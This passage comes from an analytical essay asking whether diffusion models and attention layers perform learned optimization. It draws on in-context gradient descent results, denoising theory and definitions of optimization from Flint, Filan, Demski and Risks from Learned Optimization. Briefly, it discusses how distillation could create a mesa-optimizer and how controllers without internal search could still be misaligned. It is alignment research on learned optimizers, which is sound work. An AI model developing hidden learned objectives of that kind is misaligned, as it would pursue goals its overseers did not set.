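where s_k is the k-th item and Φ is the current estimate of the matrix. The network holds Φ in its activity, not in its weights. They proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out a gradient step on L. Attention lets each item draw information from earlier ones, and the linear version leaves out the softmax, a nonlinear weighting that standard transformers use.

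Trained networks with one linear layer did almost exactly this. In deeper linear networks, a formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. In standard transformers, the first layer combined each item with the one before it, producing the pairs that L requires. As sequences grew longer, the prediction errors of networks with three and seven layers then fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned those steps for accuracy, not to match the networks. In a workshop abstract with the same title, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues describe the process as building an internal objective and then solving it.

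This fits the four parts of the definition well. The candidates are possible matrices, the objective is L, and nobody programmed the search. But critics have questioned the evidence. One wrote that an earlier paper by the same group had clean results only for linear attention, where a gradient step is a linear operation, and that networks with softmax matched less closely. He also pointed out that two models can have the same loss while using different algorithms.

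The 2023 paper partly answers the first objection. When the items had enough dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues could replace any softmax layer after the first with a linear one without losing much accuracy. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (*Softmax ≥ Linear*, 2025) also extended the theory to classification with softmax attention. They found that transformers can still learn from context by gradient descent, though in a more complicated space of functions and with a step size that depends on the context.

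Another criticism applies more directly to denoisers. A program can compute a function that happens to be the gradient of some objective without containing a general procedure for taking gradients, and such a program could not switch to a different objective. One commenter argued that calling it an optimizer is vacuous, because every program does well on some objective written down afterward. Someone who replied agreed that it matters whether the objective can change, but asked how much of a circuit one could alter before it became a different circuit.

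Tweedie's formula shows how little a single gradient step proves. It can be rearranged to give

D(x, σ) = x − σ²∇E(x; σ)

So the output of any perfect denoiser is one gradient step of size σ² on the energy. For the two-point data, computing tanh(x/σ²) is enough to take that step.

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) reports on a trained attention layer that receives a noisy point and some context examples. The layer's output matches one gradient step on an energy function that is low where the examples are dense. This explains what the layer computes, but it is weak evidence of search, because Tweedie's formula guarantees that any perfect denoiser takes such a step.

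Networks with several layers could run several denoising steps in a single pass. *From Softmax to Score* proves that attention updates can implement the score-based denoising steps of diffusion models. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes a denoiser that refines a set of noisy examples over several layers, then uses them to estimate the clean points. In effect, this denoiser runs a small sampler that it learned in training. This is the best support for a learned iterative process inside a denoiser. But repeated denoising need not minimize anything, whether the process is learned or designed by people. Image generators also differ from this denoiser because they usually store information about the data in their weights instead of receiving a set of examples as input.

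### Looking for candidates

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) describes behavior that looks more like a search. It examined video diffusion models on reasoning tasks and found that the early denoising steps contained several possible solutions at once, while later steps converged on one. The paper concludes that the models explore possibilities and evaluate how plausible they are.

The paper provides evidence that solutions coexist, but the claim that the model evaluates them is an interpretation. A perfect denoiser outputs an average, so two plausible routes to a goal would both appear faintly at high noise. In the two-point example at x = 0.5 and σ = 2, the output of 0.12 is a mixture of 56% of +1 and 44% of −1. As the noise falls, one share approaches 100%, even though computing tanh(x/σ²) doesn't involve comparing the two points. For a reasoning task, computing the shares might well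 require a search, but that search would have to take place within individual calls, and the paper's evidence is about changes between calls.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) gives more direct evidence about a single pass. Its models start with hidden symbols and fill them in. When they filled in one symbol per pass, they worked backward from the goal. When they filled in eight per pass, accuracy was only 36%, and the model began to work forward from the start as well. The paper takes these forward attempts as a sign that the model had learned some lookahead of more than one step, but warns that such failures can't confirm or refute its main claims. If one pass contained a complete search for the path, filling in eight symbols at once should have been little harder than filling in one, at least when only one path is correct. Most of the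 planning therefore seems to depend on repeated passes.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) applies a diffusion model to chess as an alternative to a one-step policy with explicit search. The model learns to predict how the game might continue, which the paper reports is crucial. This shows that predicting the future can help a denoiser choose a move, but not that the denoiser compares several futures and rejects the worse ones.

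Researchers have found more direct signs of learned search in another kind of network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan, but the researchers could decode its plans from its internal activity, square by square, and the way these plans formed suggested a search.

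A similar study of a denoiser would look for several candidate outputs within one pass and an internal score that determines which one the model keeps. This kind of work has barely begun for diffusion models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which examines a text diffusion model, still lists basic experiments as future work, including transferring internal activity between denoising steps and checking whether some components specialize in early or late steps.

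### Removing the loop

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate a sampler in one or a few calls. This is possible because the probability flow ODE defines a fixed function from starting noise to finished sample. For the two-point data, that function returns the sign of x. A one-step student can learn the function without computing a score or passing through intermediate noise levels.

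Distillation removes the sampler's loop and leaves the images nearly the same, so we can't infer from the images that an optimizer produced them. But this doesn't prove that the original loop wasn't an optimizer, because a distilled student model can imitate a real optimizer too. For example, gradient descent on x²/2 always ends at 0, so its student only has to output 0. More generally, Hubinger explains in the AXRP interview that a model that searches and a model that relies on heuristics can behave identically in training and then differ on new inputs.

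Distillation would therefore be more informative if the student were tested on new inputs. IRED solved more of the harder Sudoku boards when it took more steps. If this improvement came from minimizing the energy, a one-step student trained only on easier boards should lose much of it. If an image model's student performed as well as its teacher even on unfamiliar prompts, the denoising loop was probably doing little that a fixed function could not.

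However, a student that matched its teacher on difficult new puzzles might have learned to search within its own layers. Training, rather than people, would have produced that search, so distilling a best-of-n or tree-search system could create a mesa-optimizer where there was none before. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, is some evidence that this is possible. A coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization* estimated online that it would play chess at about the level of an International Master without its tree search, and suspected that its network already does some search internally.

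### Adding noise and denoising again

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition that doesn't depend on who wrote the loop. An optimizing system moves from a broad range of configurations toward a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its estimate midway, the program still arrives at the same answer. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. The target set can have many members. For example, a tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, but in a different shape.

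We can test a diffusion model in this way by adding noise to a finished sample and denoising it again. The table gives the probability that the sample +1 from the two-point model returns to +1, assuming a perfect denoiser and small steps.

| Noise level σ | Probability flow ODE | Reverse SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 60.2% |
| 10 | 54.0% | 50.5% |

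The sample always ends at a data point, though with enough noise it is nearly as likely to end at the other one. If the target set is both data points, the model passes Flint's test. Something similar should hold for photographs, because the sampler approaches the thin surface on which images lie, according to Permenter and Yuan's theorem. This is the best argument for calling an ordinary diffusion model an optimizing system, because that surface is a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

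The test gives a different result when the data fill the space. For standard normal data, the target set would be the whole line. If we add 1 to x at σ = 1, the ODE's final result moves by 0.71, with no tendency to return. Repeated noising and denoising, however, restores the distribution. With the reverse SDE and noise at σ = 1, a value of 5 becomes 2.5 on average after one round and 0.16 after five, while values that start at 0, the most probable point, spread out again.

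Denoising a photograph removes grain because grainy pictures fall outside the surface where realistic pictures lie. But it doesn't tend to undo a realistic change made near the end of sampling, such as a different hat, because the changed picture is still on that surface. The sampler also depends on having the right noise level. If a disturbance adds more noise than the schedule allows for, the denoiser can treat some of the noise as detail.

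Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. A single denoiser pass and a one-step student should not count as optimizing systems either, even if the student's images are nearly identical to those of a sampler that meets Flint's definition. So Flint's definition, like Hubinger and colleagues', depends on how a system reaches its result.

Flint also asks whether a very small change can give a system a different target. A few changes to a robot's memory can give it a new goal, but no similarly small change gives a new target to a ball rolling into a valley. An unguided image model is more like the ball, because changing its target usually means retraining it. Prompts and rewards make the target easy to change, so by this standard a tree search over denoising steps is a much clearer optimizing system than the sampler alone.

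### Bottle caps and utility functions

The bottle cap example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper comes from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, in which Filan credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan argues against defining a system as optimizing any quantity that would be much lower without it. Under such a definition, a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance, because the owner couldn't earn money without a liver.

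Ordinary sampling would also qualify under the definition that Filan rejects. For data made up of 3,072 standard normal values, the data energy averages about 155,000 nats in noise at σ = 10 and 1,536 nats in finished samples. Without the sampler, the energy would have stayed about a hundred times higher. But the lower energy is a by-product of sampling, as a bank balance is a by-product of a working liver. Gradient descent on the energy would have reached zero, which sampling would not do however many steps were added.

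Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimizers, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a backup program would supply an equally good picture if a best-of-n search failed. The search would then make no difference to the reward, even though it would still be selecting the highest-scoring of n pictures.

Filan prefers a definition based on a system's internal workings. He counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can tell that each iteration improves its objective a little. By this standard, distance to the data is the best candidate for an ordinary sampler's objective, since it falls at every step under Permenter and Yuan's assumptions. The energy of the data is a worse candidate, because a point in the two-point example can move away from +1 before it returns. Filan later wrote that he knew of no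 definition that would let people identify an optimizer from its mechanism alone.

The density a diffusion model learns is not a goal, though people can easily mistake it for one. In one forum discussion, a commenter claimed that the basic Stable Diffusion model, without guidance, has a utility function (a function that ranks outcomes by desirability). The commenter reasoned that the network learns the derivative of a density, that the density serves as the utility, and that the denoising steps are actions. Another participant replied that samplers don't search for the point of highest density, and that such a search would find the "most modal" image at best and an adversarial example at worst. The participant allowed that many things have a utility function in the loose sense that it is useful to model them as having consistent preferences. The commenter then agreed that the original claim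 was wrong.

Karczewski and colleagues' high-density cartoons support the reply, because if density were the model's utility, its normal outputs would be very poor choices. Objectives over whole distributions or complete sampling policies don't support the claim either, since they don't rank individual images as the commenter's utility function was supposed to.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues. In his terms, a selection process generates options, gets feedback on each, and eventually outputs one. A control process has only one attempt, and each action changes what it can do next. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may steer by formulas without comparing routes. Demski argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. It excludes bottle caps, as intended, but also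 plants and guided missiles, which are much more capable than bottle caps.

An ordinary diffusion sampler is closer to control, because it follows one path, can't go back, and starts each step where the last one ended. The reverse SDE matches control fairly exactly, since the score is the best possible push for an objective that combines the final energy with a penalty for pushing. The case for calling an unguided diffusion model an optimizer is therefore strongest when optimization is understood as control. However, Demski measures control by how small a target the system hits. Realistic images are a small target as a group, but the sampler doesn't aim for any particular one, and its objective favors spreading the results over all of them.

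Best-of-n and tree search are selection processes that choose among options the denoiser generates. A diffusion planner that generates 50 plans, selects one and acts on it combines selection with control. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller as the best known way to build powerful controllers.

Demski warns that a controller with no internal search could still be badly misaligned, though not through explicitly planned deception. A *Risks from Learned Optimization* coauthor replied that selection seemed more important because, given a very unfamiliar input, a selection process still chooses something that scores well on its objective, while a controller is more likely to stop working. The coauthor had little confidence in this argument and acknowledged that the damage ultimately comes from behavior.

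Image samplers mostly behave as we would expect from the argument. When strong guidance or a push toward extreme density takes them outside the region covered in training, they produce extreme colors or nonsense rather than skillfully pursuing a different goal.
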